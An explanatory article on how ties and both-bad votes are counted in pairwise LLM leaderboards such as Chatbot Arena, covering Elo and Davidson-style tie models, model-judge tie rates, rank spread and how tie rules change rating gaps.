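Programming exercises with automatic tests make it possible to check directly whether two correct answers lead to a tie. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied "vibe-testing", in which people try models on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards. For each of 100 short Python problems, they had language models compare two answers from the point of view of four imaginary users, ranging from a beginner to an advanced developer.

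The study contains two very different sets of tie rates. In the main analysis, a model won if only its code passed the tests. Otherwise, the judges compared the answers on several qualities, such as clarity and tone, and the researchers combined the verdicts. In a separate check, they recorded a tie whenever both models passed, whatever the judges preferred. For the original wording of the problems, the results across the four users were:

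| Models | Ties if passing both counts as a tie | Ties in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o | 93% | 0–2% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 0–2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 4B | 82–83% | 1–3% |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B | 95–96% | 3–5% |

The high rates in the first column follow from the rule. They show roughly how often both models solved the problem, and are not evidence that anyone saw the answers as equal. In the second column, the judges almost always preferred one of the two solutions.

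Part of this is arithmetic, because weighted scores for several qualities rarely cancel out exactly. When Itzhak and colleagues gave every quality the same weight, ties rose to between 9% and 17% for the two Qwen models and to between 2% and 8% for the others. The Qwen models also tied most often when verdicts that changed after the answers were shown in reverse order counted as ties. They are two sizes of the same model, so their solutions may well have been alike. This is some evidence that near-equality, or at least similarity between answers, causes ties.

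When the researchers also rewrote the problems to suit each imaginary user, the tie rate fell to between 53% and 86% under the rule that two passing answers are a tie. The rewrites added constraints and sometimes changed the answer format, which can make a correct program fail the original tests, so the drop does not show that personal queries produce fewer ties because they are more subjective. In the main analysis, ties stayed at 4% or less after the rewriting.

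The imaginary users disagreed widely about the original problems. The models preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-OSS-20B in 91% of cases when judging for the advanced developer, but in only 3% when judging for the beginner. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to give brief solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. An objective problem can therefore lead to split votes when users want different things from a correct answer.

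Real users seem to judge similarly. In a survey of 51 volunteers, most of them with a technical background, 92% said they judged answers on correctness, 59% on clarity and 41% on how well the answer fitted their work. A correct answer can still lose on clarity or fit.

Language models are poor substitutes for people in judging ties, however, because their tie rates depend heavily on the model and the way it is prompted. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs when it rated each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Its tie rate was only 3.9% when it compared 7,000 pairs directly with a tie as one of the options. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Mistral-7B judged up to 92% of comparisons to be ties.

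Mikhailov and colleagues found that model judges generally declare fewer ties than people do. When the five best judges agreed with each other but not with the human annotator, they had usually picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. The low tie rates on the coding problems may therefore reflect how model judges vote more than how programmers would.

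## Whether a tie should change the models' ratings

Counting a tie as half a win for each model moves their ratings closer together. This makes sense if ties show that the models are close, but it adds error if ties mostly come from easy queries or indifferent voters. When Tang and colleagues left ties out of the updates, the ratings predicted votes slightly better. Ties may still be useful, because a rating system can use them without pulling the two ratings together as strongly as half credit does.

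### Predicting votes with and without ties

Tang and colleagues went through their text, search and image battles in chronological order. For each battle, a rating system used the current ratings to predict a win for A, a win for B or a tie. It then used the vote to update the ratings, so no vote could influence its own prediction.

They tested Elo, TrueSkill, a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after each battle, and Glicko-2, a chess system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Each system ran once with all updates and once without updates after ties, but had to predict ties both times. The shares of correct predictions for search and image battles were:

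| System | Search, all updates | Search, no tie updates | Images, all updates | Images, no tie updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94% | 45.03% | 42.80% | 45.07% |
| Glicko-2 | 46.95% | 47.91% | 46.88% | 47.03% |
| Bradley-Terry | 46.28% | 47.29% | 46.96% | 47.46% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86% | 46.90% | 47.17% | 47.45% |

Tang and colleagues report relative gains, so Elo's rise from 43.94% to 45.03% counts as 2.5%. Averaged over the three datasets and two accuracy measures, the gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The gains were statistically significant in 18 of 23 cases, and the exceptions were all in the two smaller datasets.

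As a control, they skipped the same number of updates at random, whether or not the vote was a tie. This changed the average accuracy by 0.1% or less, so fewer updates alone do not improve the predictions.

The gains are small, and none of the systems predicts votes well. Between 30 and 40% of the battles were ties, so always predicting a tie would be almost as accurate as Elo.

The second measure of accuracy covers only decisive votes and does not let the system predict a tie, so it depends only on which model has the higher rating. For text battles, leaving out tie updates raised this accuracy slightly, from 61.26% to 61.85% for Glicko-2, from 60.85% to 61.30% for Bradley-Terry and from 61.52% to 62.01% for TrueSkill. The only decline was for TrueSkill on image battles, from 69.95% to 69.74%.

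This is evidence against pulling ratings together after a tie, or at least against doing so as strongly as these systems do. It doesn't apply to every use of ties, since the systems still used past ties to determine when to predict one.

### When to predict a tie

Tang and colleagues gave the other three systems a draw margin like TrueSkill's, so these systems predict a tie when the models' expected scores differ by no more than the margin. They tried margins from 0.05 to 0.45, which correspond to rating gaps of 17 to 168 points on the Elo scale.

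They chose the best margin using the first 5% of each dataset, with tie updates included, and kept the same margin when they left those updates out. Without half credit for ties, the gaps between ratings are wider, so the same margin predicts fewer ties. That alone could change the accuracy and affect the comparison.

Tang and colleagues argue that choosing a separate margin for the version without tie updates might have unfairly favoured it. A margin chosen with tie updates should, if anything, favour keeping them. But they chose the margin using only the first 5% of the search data, about 1,200 battles, when all the models had just started with the same rating, so it may not have suited the later battles.

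The right margin is also very sensitive to the tie rate. Under Davidson's formula, if equally rated models tie in 40% of their battles, a tie is the most likely outcome only when the rating gap is below 100 points. If they tie in 35%, the gap must be below 26 points, and if they tie in a third or less, a tie is never the most likely outcome.

To check whether the margin mattered, Tang and colleagues varied it and plotted accuracy on ties against accuracy on decisive votes. Leaving out tie updates gave better results along the whole curve. Wider rating gaps alone could not produce this result, because if every gap doubled, a suitably wider margin would predict ties in exactly the same battles and the curve would not change.

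### Smaller steps might work as well

The control with random omissions does not rule out another explanation, that the ratings moved too much after each battle. Elo's step size K is constant, so a model's rating keeps fluctuating around its long-run level, and a larger K makes the fluctuations larger.

Suppose that models A and B meet repeatedly, that 35% of their battles are ties and that A wins 60% of the decisive votes. The table shows the approximate long-run results:

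| Treatment of ties | K | Average gap | Typical fluctuation in the gap | How often B has the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit | 32 | 45 points | 60 points | 22% |
| Left out | 32 | 70 points | 75 points | 17% |
| Half credit | 21 | 45 points | 48 points | 17% |

Giving each model half credit for a tie narrows the gap between their ratings more than it reduces the fluctuations, so the weaker model has the higher rating more often. Leaving out ties solves this, but so does keeping them and reducing K by about a third. Skipping updates at random makes no difference in the long run, because the remaining updates have the same mixture of ties and decisive votes and are just as large.

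Tang and colleagues describe tuning the draw margin but not K, and they don't report the value of K. Their results fit this explanation. Elo and their version of Bradley-Terry, which have constant step sizes, gained the most from leaving out ties. Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, which make smaller changes to ratings that are more certain, gained less. They still gained, so step size is probably not the whole explanation. Rerunning Elo with several values of K would show how much of its 3.0% gain comes from the ties themselves.

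### How far a tie should move the ratings

The appropriate size of the update after a tie depends on how likely the tie was. Statistical rating systems adjust the ratings to make the observed vote more probable. With Davidson's formula, the logarithm of the probability of a tie is

log P(tie) = log ν − log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

where d is the rating gap and ν is the tie parameter. The slope of this expression with respect to d tells us how strongly a tie pulls the ratings together:

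pull = (1/2) × (e^(d/2) − e^(−d/2)) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

A tie's pull is zero when the ratings are equal and grows as the gap widens. By the same calculation, a win for the stronger model widens the gap by 1/2 minus the pull, and a win for the weaker one narrows it by 1/2 plus the pull. The system multiplies all these amounts by its step size.

For a gap of one unit, or 174 Elo points, the results are:

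| Tie parameter ν | Expected tie rate | A tie narrows the gap by | A win for the stronger model widens it by | A win for the weaker model narrows it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (half credit) | 0% | 0.231 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.160 | 0.340 | 0.660 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.583 |

When ν is zero, the formula gives ties zero probability, yet a tie would move the ratings just as half credit does. As ν rises, ties become less surprising and should move the ratings less. A higher ν should also make a win by the stronger model count for more and a win by the weaker one count for somewhat less.

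*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019) derives this update as a small change to Elo. A tie still scores 0.5, but the stronger model's expected score includes half the probability of a tie. This brings the expected score closer to 0.5, so the stronger model loses fewer points from a tie.

They also found a probability formula that exactly fits ordinary Elo with half credit for ties. If A's expected score is E, A wins with probability E², B wins with probability (1 − E)², and they tie with probability 2E(1 − E). This is Davidson's formula with ν equal to 2 and all the rating gaps doubled. Half credit therefore has a consistent interpretation, but only if equal models tie in half of their battles, and ties are less common than that on Chatbot Arena.

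Szczecinski and Djebbi tested their update on ten seasons of English Premier League football and found little improvement over ordinary Elo ratings. They set ν to 0.7, which suits a league where a quarter of matches are draws. Their average prediction error, on a logarithmic score where lower is better, was about 0.97, compared with 0.98 for ordinary Elo and 0.95 for probabilities from a betting site. Using a single, better tie parameter for every battle might not help language model ratings much either.

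Giving each query its own tie parameter could matter more. In the examination model described earlier, the tie parameter ν depends on the query's difficulty. For models with abilities 1 and 0 and a query with difficulty −3, ν is about 33 and the pull of a tie is only 0.015. Half credit pulls about 16 times as hard. A win for the stronger model on that query should widen the gap by 0.485, instead of the 0.269 it gets under half credit. If very easy queries do have high tie parameters, half credit gives too much weight to their ties and too little to the stronger model's wins.

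### Leaving ties out also depends on a formula

Whether leaving out ties gives the right rating gap between two models depends on how voters decide. In Davidson's formula, the odds that model A wins a decisive vote depend only on the rating gap, not on the tie parameter. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes this as a "gated model", because one part determines whether the vote is decisive and the other determines who wins. If voters follow this formula, the gap can be estimated correctly from decisive votes alone.

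Rao and Kupper's threshold doesn't allow this separation. It removes close calls from the decisive votes, so those that remain exaggerate the stronger model's advantage. The next table shows the gap that each method would find after many battles if the true gap were 174 points and equal models tied a third of the time:

| How voters decide | Estimated gap without ties | Estimated gap with half credit |
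|---|---|---|
| Davidson's formula | 174 points | 115 points |
| Rao and Kupper's threshold | 228 points | 156 points |

Leaving out ties is exactly right under Davidson's formula, but counting each tie as half a win for both models comes closer if voters have a threshold. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls half credit a common heuristic and describes a statistical model that explicitly includes ties as more natural, though this still requires choosing a formula. If two models' ratings differ by one unit and equal models tie a third of the time, a tie has a pull of 0.16 in Davidson's formula and 0.42 in Rao and Kupper's.

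When Davidson's formula is fitted to one pair of models alone, the number of ties does not affect the gap between their ratings. In the earlier example with 50 wins for A, 20 for B and 30 ties, the gap is 159 points, the same as when ties are left out. It would still be 159 points with 930 ties, although voters would then have a preference in only 7% of battles. With half credit for ties, the same change would reduce the gap from 108 points to 10. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) argues that the number of ties should matter here, and cites the same objection from the statistician H. A. David.

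The disagreement is partly about what the rating gap should measure. The 159 points correctly describe how often each model wins when a voter has a preference, but not how often voters have one, which may matter more to someone choosing a model. A model that is better in 7% of battles is hardly worth paying much more for.

This objection applies less to a leaderboard that uses one tie parameter for all pairs. With ν fixed at 1, the gap is 162 points with 30 ties and 16 points with 930, because 930 ties would be very unlikely if the models were far apart. The shared parameter makes ties informative about the gap, but it also brings back the original problem, because the formula would wrongly count the 930 ties as evidence that the models are close even if they came from easy queries.

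### How much ties reveal about the gap

Even if voters follow Davidson's formula exactly and the tie parameter is known, ties add little information about the gap between similar models. When equal models tie a third of the time, including ties makes an estimate of the gap as precise as collecting this many more decisive votes:

| Rating gap | Equivalent increase in decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% |
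| 100 points | 3% |
| 200 points | 11% |
| 400 points | 45% |

The tie rate barely changes with the rating gap between two models when that gap is small. Most Arena battles are between models less than 200 points apart, so leaving out ties usually loses little information about the gap. Including ties with the wrong tie parameter could easily do more harm.

Lee also leaves out ties, as a best case for detecting which of two models is better. For the tenth-percentile pair in the tie analysis, a 90% chance of detecting the difference requires 186 votes when ties are left out, 300 when each model gets half credit for a tie, and 385 when each tie counts against one of the two models.

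The increase from 186 to 300 exaggerates how many more battles are needed when ties count as half a win. The calculation accounts for the smaller lead but treats a half vote as being as noisy as a win or a loss, although a vote that always counts as 0.5 adds no random variation. With a tie rate of 21%, it takes about 235 battles to collect 186 decisive votes, and half credit needs about the same number of battles. Counting ties as half a win therefore makes little difference when deciding which model is ahead.

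Ties are more useful for showing that two models are about equally good. Lee points out that failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none, because the study may have too few votes. Suppose A beats B by six votes to four. We learn very little from these ten votes, because the true odds could be far from even. If the same people also cast 990 tie votes, we can tell that they rarely prefer either model on this mix of queries. Leaving out the ties would make the two cases look identical.

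Glickman warns that ignoring ties can make predictions less accurate, particularly when ties are frequent and not random. This doesn't directly contradict the result of Tang and colleagues, because their systems ignored ties when updating the ratings but still predicted them, whereas a formula that leaves out ties entirely cannot predict one. In Glickman's chess formula, a draw is mild evidence that both players are strong, because strong players draw more often. Giving each player half credit for a draw cannot raise both ratings, since any points that one player gains come from the other.

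### Learning a tie parameter for each query

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a system by Frick and colleagues, estimates models' strengths for each query and can also estimate a tie parameter for that query. It can therefore keep ties without assuming that they mean the same thing on every query. Training adjusts the system to assign higher probabilities to the votes people actually cast.

Almost every query has only one vote, so the system has to learn from votes on similar queries. If people often vote for a tie on simple unit conversions, the system can predict a high tie parameter for a new conversion. Nobody has to rate the query's difficulty or subjectivity first, or decide whether the ties come from matching answers or bored voters. However, a tie parameter for each query doesn't account for pairs of models that tie unusually often.

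#### Separating good ties from bad ones

Frick and colleagues call their version with the imaginary bad model, which keeps plain ties separate from both-bad votes, the grounded Rao-Kupper model. If A and B have strengths a and b on a query, and η is the query's threshold for a tie, the probabilities are

P(A wins) = e^a / (e^a + e^(b + η) + 1)

P(B wins) = e^b / (e^b + e^(a + η) + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

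P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins) − P(both bad)

Here is how the probabilities change when two models are equally strong and e^η, the tie parameter in this formula, is 2:

| e^a and e^b | Strength of each model | Each model wins | Plain tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 32% | 31% | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.2 | −1.6 | 12.5% | 4% | 71% |

In every row, the rating gap is zero and each model wins half of the decisive votes. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would therefore give the two models equal ratings, whether or not ties count as half a win for each. But the models usually satisfy the voter in the first row and usually both fail in the last.

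In the grounded model, a both-bad vote lowers both models' strengths, and a plain tie between equal models raises them. The votes therefore provide evidence about absolute as well as relative quality. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, decisive votes provide evidence only about relative quality, because adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves the predictions unchanged. This measure of absolute quality is still not fully objective, because the models will look weaker if voters become more demanding.

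#### How well it works

Frick and colleagues compared their query-specific leaderboards with the usual averaged one on Chatbot Arena data and concluded that theirs better captured differences in the models' performance. Their leaderboards improved with scale, following a power law similar to the one for language models. The researchers also built a router that sends each query to a model *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* predicts will do well on it. The router took first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025.

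These results support predicting strengths separately for each query, but they don't show how much the tie parameter helps. The averaged leaderboard gives each model the same strength on every query, so a system that predicts which models are good at mathematics and which at poetry can beat it without modelling ties well. The router's success is even less informative about ties, because the router only has to choose a strong model, and raising a query's tie parameter doesn't change which model is strongest.

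A more direct test would train two versions of the system on the same votes, both predicting the models' strengths for each query. One version would use a single tie parameter for all queries, and the other would use a separate one for each query. Comparing how well they predict new votes would show whether query-specific tie parameters are useful. Comparing their strengths with those from a third version, trained only on decisive votes, would show whether ties improve the ratings or only help to predict more ties.

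## How tie rates affect the reading of a leaderboard

When a leaderboard counts each tie as half a win for both models, the rating gap between them depends on how often the stronger model wins and how often voters pick a winner, but readers usually see only the gap.

### Different gaps from the same preferences

Suppose that people who choose between models A and B choose A two-thirds of the time. These are the results of 100 battles at four tie rates, with both-bad votes counted as ties:

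| Tie rate | A wins | B wins | Gap with ties dropped | Gap with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67 | 33 | 120 points | 120 points |
| 20% | 53 | 27 | 120 points | 95 points |
| 35% | 43 | 22 | 120 points | 76 points |
| 50% | 33 | 17 | 120 points | 58 points |

The gap between two models' ratings gives the ratio of wins to losses if ties are dropped, and the difference between wins and losses if ties get half credit. With half credit, a lead of 76 points means that A wins about 22 more battles than it loses out of every 100, whatever the tie rate.

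Giving half credit for ties makes rating gaps from different sets of queries hard to compare. Suppose model A wins two-thirds of the decisive votes on every kind of query, and ties make up half the battles on trivial queries and a fifth of the battles on other queries. If trivial queries grow from 20% of the total to 50%, the overall tie rate rises from 26% to 35%, and A's lead shrinks from 88 points to 76 even though the models haven't changed.

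Excluding easy queries probably has a smaller effect in practice. By the estimates given earlier, removing the queries that GPT-4.1 rated 0 for difficulty would lower a 35% tie rate to between 31.5% and 34%. A's lead would then rise from 76 points to between 78 and 81.

How ties are counted also makes little difference in rating points when two models are close. The battle counts in LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) show that between 31% and 34% of the battles between Meta's Llama 3-70B and each of five leading competitors were ties. Llama 3 won 47.7% of its decisive votes against GPT-4-Turbo, which puts it 16 points behind if ties are dropped and 11 points behind if each tie is counted as half a win.

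### When ties can change the order

Half credit can never put B ahead of A if A wins most of the decisive votes between them, because it only moves A's share closer to 50%. But ratings also depend on battles with other models, and there a difference in tie rates can change the order. Suppose that A and B never meet, but both play model C:

| | Share of decisive votes against C | Tie rate against C | Lead over C, ties dropped | Lead over C, half credit |
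|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 147 points | 85 points |
| B | 68% | 20% | 131 points | 103 points |

A leaderboard could rank model A above model B if it drops ties, but reverse their order if it counts each tie as half a win. Ameli and colleagues found that some pairs of models tie more readily than others, so this reversal could happen between closely ranked models.

The top place can depend on very few votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the smallest changes that would replace the leader in a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, and found that reversing three votes or deleting five was enough. These were the most influential votes they could find, and random changes affected the ranking far less. Still, the rule for ties affects about a third of all votes, so a narrow lead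 that appears under only one tie rule is weak evidence that a model is better.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 on expert queries

Ratings can change a great deal when a leaderboard includes only demanding queries. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared general scores with scores from Arena Expert, which uses only queries that seem to come from experts. The data are from December 1, 2025, and LMArena adjusted the scores for the style of the answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 changed places:

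| Model | General score | Expert score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |

Opus was 5 points behind Grok on general queries but led by 105 points on expert queries. Fewer ties on expert queries can't explain this reversal, because they would only widen Grok's existing lead. If the scores count a tie as half a win and 35% of general votes are ties, a 5-point deficit means that Opus wins about 49% of the decisive votes. Removing every tie would only increase the deficit to 8 points. To lead by 105 points, Opus would need about 65% of the decisive votes if there were no ties, or 73% if the tie rate stayed at 35%. Voters who chose a side must therefore have favored Opus more often on expert queries.

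Different tie rates against other opponents could not plausibly explain the reversal either. If both models mostly play opponents rated about 1350, a 105-point lead from ties alone would require Opus to stop tying with them entirely and Grok's tie rate to rise from 35% to 58%.

Fewer ties would instead stretch the whole scale. If the tie rate fell from 35% to 20%, a model 150 points above its typical opponent would gain about 41 points, and one 150 points below would lose as many. Some of LMArena's results fit this pattern. Google's Gemma models, which are small and relatively weak, scored 33 to 70 points lower on expert queries than on general ones. But stretching cannot explain why Grok 4.1, which was near the top of the general ranking, lost 25 points.

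A lower tie rate on expert queries could also explain part of a broader result. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert queries, while the others lost a median of 9. If the reasoning models were already stronger on general queries, fewer ties would increase their lead even if the decisive votes split the same way.

LMSYS found a similar reversal in 2024. In a sample of 1,000 battles, Llama 3's win rate against leading models fell from above 50% to the low 40s as queries met more of the seven hardness criteria. Llama 3 did best on open-ended writing and brainstorming, and worst on closed technical tasks such as mathematics and translation.

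Tie rates for expert and general queries would show how much of the wider spread comes from stretching, but Arena does not seem to publish them. Arena's guide to the leaderboard (Arena, 2026) describes columns for each model's rank, range of ranks, score, number of votes and price, but none for ties.

The closest published breakdown covers Search Arena, where models can search the web. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) chart the votes for eight kinds of query, including subjective and knowledge-intensive ones, but discuss ties only by language. German had the smallest share of ties among the six most common languages, which they take as a sign that models often differ in how well they handle German.

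### How many votes it takes to find a difference

A small rating gap may be real, or it may be an accident of who happened to vote. For a direct comparison of two models, Lee gives a rule for the number of decisive votes needed:

n = 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the stronger model's share of the decisive votes minus one half. The rule assumes a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and a 90% chance of finding a real one. These correspond to 1.96 and 1.28 standard deviations on the bell curve, and a single vote near an even split has a variance of 1/4. The constant is therefore (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4, or about 2.63.

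If a model wins 56% of decisive votes, δ is 0.06 and the rule gives 2.63 / 0.0036, or about 731 votes. Halving the lead quadruples the number. The last column of this table adds the battles that end in ties:

| Share of decisive votes | Gap with ties dropped | Decisive votes needed | Battles needed at a 35% tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 120 points | 95 | 146 |
| 60% | 70 points | 263 | 405 |
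| 56% | 42 points | 731 | 1,124 |
| 53% | 21 points | 2,922 | 4,496 |
| 51% | 7 points | 26,300 | 40,462 |

Lee's 56% comes from an imagined pilot of 50 votes, too few for a reliable estimate. If a model wins 28 of 50 votes, its true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. At 70%, 66 votes would be enough to detect the difference, and at 50% there would be no difference to detect, so the figure of 731 votes is a rough planning estimate.

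According to Lee, a pair of models on Chatbot Arena typically receives at most 500 votes. With 500 decisive votes, a test would fail to detect a true 56% to 44% preference between two models about a quarter of the time. A leaderboard can detect such differences more reliably because it also uses each model's battles with other models, even when the two rarely meet.

#### "No difference found" and "equal"

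A nearly even split of votes does not show that two models are equal. Llama 3 won 50.06% of its 1,620 decisive votes against Gemini 1.5, but the 95% interval is about 47.6% to 52.5%, so either model could be ahead by up to about 17 rating points.

Showing that two models are nearly equal requires choosing the largest difference that would be negligible and collecting enough votes to rule out anything larger. An even split of 500 decisive votes rules out only gaps above about 30 points. Ruling out gaps above 10 points takes about 4,600 decisive votes, or about 7,100 battles if 35% end in ties.

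A leaderboard result applies only to the mixture of queries used to produce it. For example, Llama 3 was about level with the leading models overall, but won around 60% of its battles against them on open-ended creative queries.

#### Narrower intervals with half credit

Counting ties as half a win makes scores look more precise than dropping ties does. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. At a 35% tie rate, 650 of those votes are decisive. If the model is about as strong as its opponents and their ratings are already known, the 95% interval around its score is about ±27 points when ties are dropped and ±17 points when they count as half a win.

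This does not make it easier to tell models apart, because the gaps between close models shrink by the same 35%. A 10-point gap on a leaderboard with many ties can therefore be as well established as a 15-point gap on one without ties.

### Rank spread

Arena expresses the uncertainty in its rankings as a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank that a model could plausibly have. LMArena calculates it from the models' confidence intervals:

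- **Best rank:** 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- **Worst rank:** 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

For example:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1475 | 1470–1480 | 1–2 |
| B | 1467 | 1462–1472 | 1–3 |
| C | 1460 | 1455–1465 | 2–3 |

No model's interval lies entirely above B's, so B could be first. The intervals of both A and C reach above 1462, so B could also be third.

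LMArena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By this rule, A and C are tied because either could be second, even though their intervals do not overlap and A is clearly ahead. A and B are also tied, but the 8-point gap between them is statistically significant if the errors in their scores are independent. A "tie" on the leaderboard can therefore include models that the votes separate fairly well.

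Each model also has a raw rank, which follows the order of the scores and has no ties. LMArena used to publish only the best rank in the spread. This favoured new models, because a model with few votes has a wide interval and so could plausibly rank very high.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model shrinks both the point gaps between models and the confidence intervals, so it should have little effect on rank spreads, provided that the intervals are calculated to reflect the smaller variation in votes that include ties. Rank spreads are therefore a better guide than point gaps for comparing leaderboards with different tie rates.

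### How Arena counts ties now

Arena's older code gave half credit for both ties and both-bad votes. Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* describes a faster version that kept this rule.

Arena has since replaced this code with its Arena-Rank package, and the current rule is less clear. Arena's short example loads the results of 140,000 battles and fits a Bradley-Terry model without first removing the ties. This suggests that ties still count, probably as half a win, but neither the package announcement nor Arena's FAQ explains how. A programmer could find out by reading the code, which is open source.

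Some newer votes cannot be ties. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two. It announced on May 12 that these votes would count towards the leaderboards. Users in these battles can skip the vote, but Arena discards the skips, so every vote it keeps is decisive.

This change could widen rating gaps. If a fifth of all votes came from these battles and the rest had a 35% tie rate, the overall tie rate would be 28%. A model that wins two-thirds of decisive votes would then lead by 85 points instead of 76. The battles also involve longer and harder queries and more coding, so the decisive votes may change too. Anyone comparing gaps from before and after May 2026 would have to allow for both effects.

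Other researchers use different rules for the same votes. Stanford AIMS Lab scores a tie as 0.5 in its database of Arena results, but scores a both-bad vote as 0, the same as a loss.

### Ties when a language model is the judge

Many leaderboards use a language model instead of people to compare answers, and its tie rate can be very different. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the same Search Arena battles as human voters, using the 5,103 in which the user asked a single query:

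| Verdict | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 20.5% | 4.25%, including cases where both answers are poor |
| Both bad | 11.4% | No separate option |
| One answer better | 68.1% | 95.75% |

GPT-4.1 usually picked a winner even when people did not. The published counts imply that it declared a tie in about 9% of the battles that people called a tie or "both bad". When people picked a winner, GPT-4.1 picked the same one about two-thirds of the time.

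The instructions given to GPT-4.1 may explain some of the difference. It was told to declare a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, but a person can call two quite different answers a tie because both are good enough.

These tie rates would produce different leaderboards even if people and GPT-4.1 agreed on every winner. If a tie counts as half a win, a model that wins two-thirds of decisive votes leads its opponent by 80 points at the human tie rate of 32%, but by 115 points at GPT-4.1's rate. The wider gap would not mean that GPT-4.1 was better at telling the models apart.

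#### Newer results with the same judge

GPT-4.1's own tie rate also changes with its instructions. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had it compare answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, to 500 difficult mathematics and coding queries. The answers stayed the same, but the tie rate varied from 18% to 53%:

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 explains its reasoning first | GPT-4.1 gives only a verdict |
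|---|---|---|
| Standard criteria | 18.5% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy comes first | 21.1% | 52.7% |

Telling GPT-4.1 that the queries were coding tasks lowered each figure by at most 2.5 percentage points. The verdict-only instructions also left out other steps, such as checking for errors, so the missing explanation may not be the only reason for the extra ties.

Some of the extra ties in this experiment may come from GPT-4.1 preferring one position rather than finding the answers equally good. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts. If it slightly preferred whichever answer came first, the two verdicts would cancel out and count as a tie.

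The ties were also hard to reproduce. When Yorke repeated the standard setup unchanged, 43% of the tied queries got a winner, while about 5% of the queries with the clearest winners changed outcome. Only six queries were ties in all 17 runs. The overall score moved by only about one point between repeats, because changes in favour of one model mostly cancelled out changes in favour of the other.

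Yorke also describes three queries for which both models' answers passed the available checks. GPT-4.1 picked a winner for each, but the winner depended on the setup. These cases show that a language model's choice of winner may depend more on the instructions than on the answers, though three cases are too few to estimate how common this is.

Tie rates from human and model judges are not comparable, and neither are rates from two studies that gave the same model different instructions. Before using a model judge to study human ties, researchers should check that its ties occur in the same battles as people's.

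### What leaderboards could publish

A leaderboard could avoid much of this confusion by publishing its tie and both-bad rates separately for easy and hard queries. Readers could then see any fall in ties when the leaderboard switches to hard queries. Separate figures for both-bad votes would show whether two close models usually satisfy or disappoint voters.

A leaderboard could publish two sets of ratings, one with ties and one without. If a model leads in both, the tie rule does not affect its position. If two models change order between the sets, readers should look at the battles behind the change before calling either model better.

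Some leaderboards already publish some data on ties. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings* gives each pair's win rate with ties excluded, along with the number of decisive battles. An NVIDIA dashboard lists every model's wins, losses and ties. Its annotators can also say how strongly they prefer an answer, reject both answers or skip the comparison.

### What a reader can check today

Anyone with basic programming skills can calculate tie rates from the 140,000 battles LMArena released in July 2025. The data list ties and both-bad votes separately, and labels show whether each query was hard, mathematical, creative or about code. With this many votes, the tie rate for hard queries should be accurate to within about half a percentage point.

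It would be best to use only the first vote in each conversation, about 70% of the data, because later battles build on earlier answers. After a decisive vote, both new models continue from the winning answer. After a tie or a both-bad vote, each continues from a different answer, which could make the next two answers less alike.

Researchers can use the same data to calculate ratings with and without ties. But the votes are from April to July 2025, before Arena Expert started and the comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 took place, so they cannot show how often people declared ties on those expert queries.

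A reader can estimate the wins and losses behind a published gap for any given tie rate. If a leaderboard counts a tie as half a win, a 40-point lead gives the higher-rated model a score of about 55.7 out of 100, or 11 to 12 more wins than losses per 100 battles. At a 20% tie rate, it wins 46 battles and loses 34. At 35%, it wins 38 and loses 27, and at 50% it wins 31 and loses 19.
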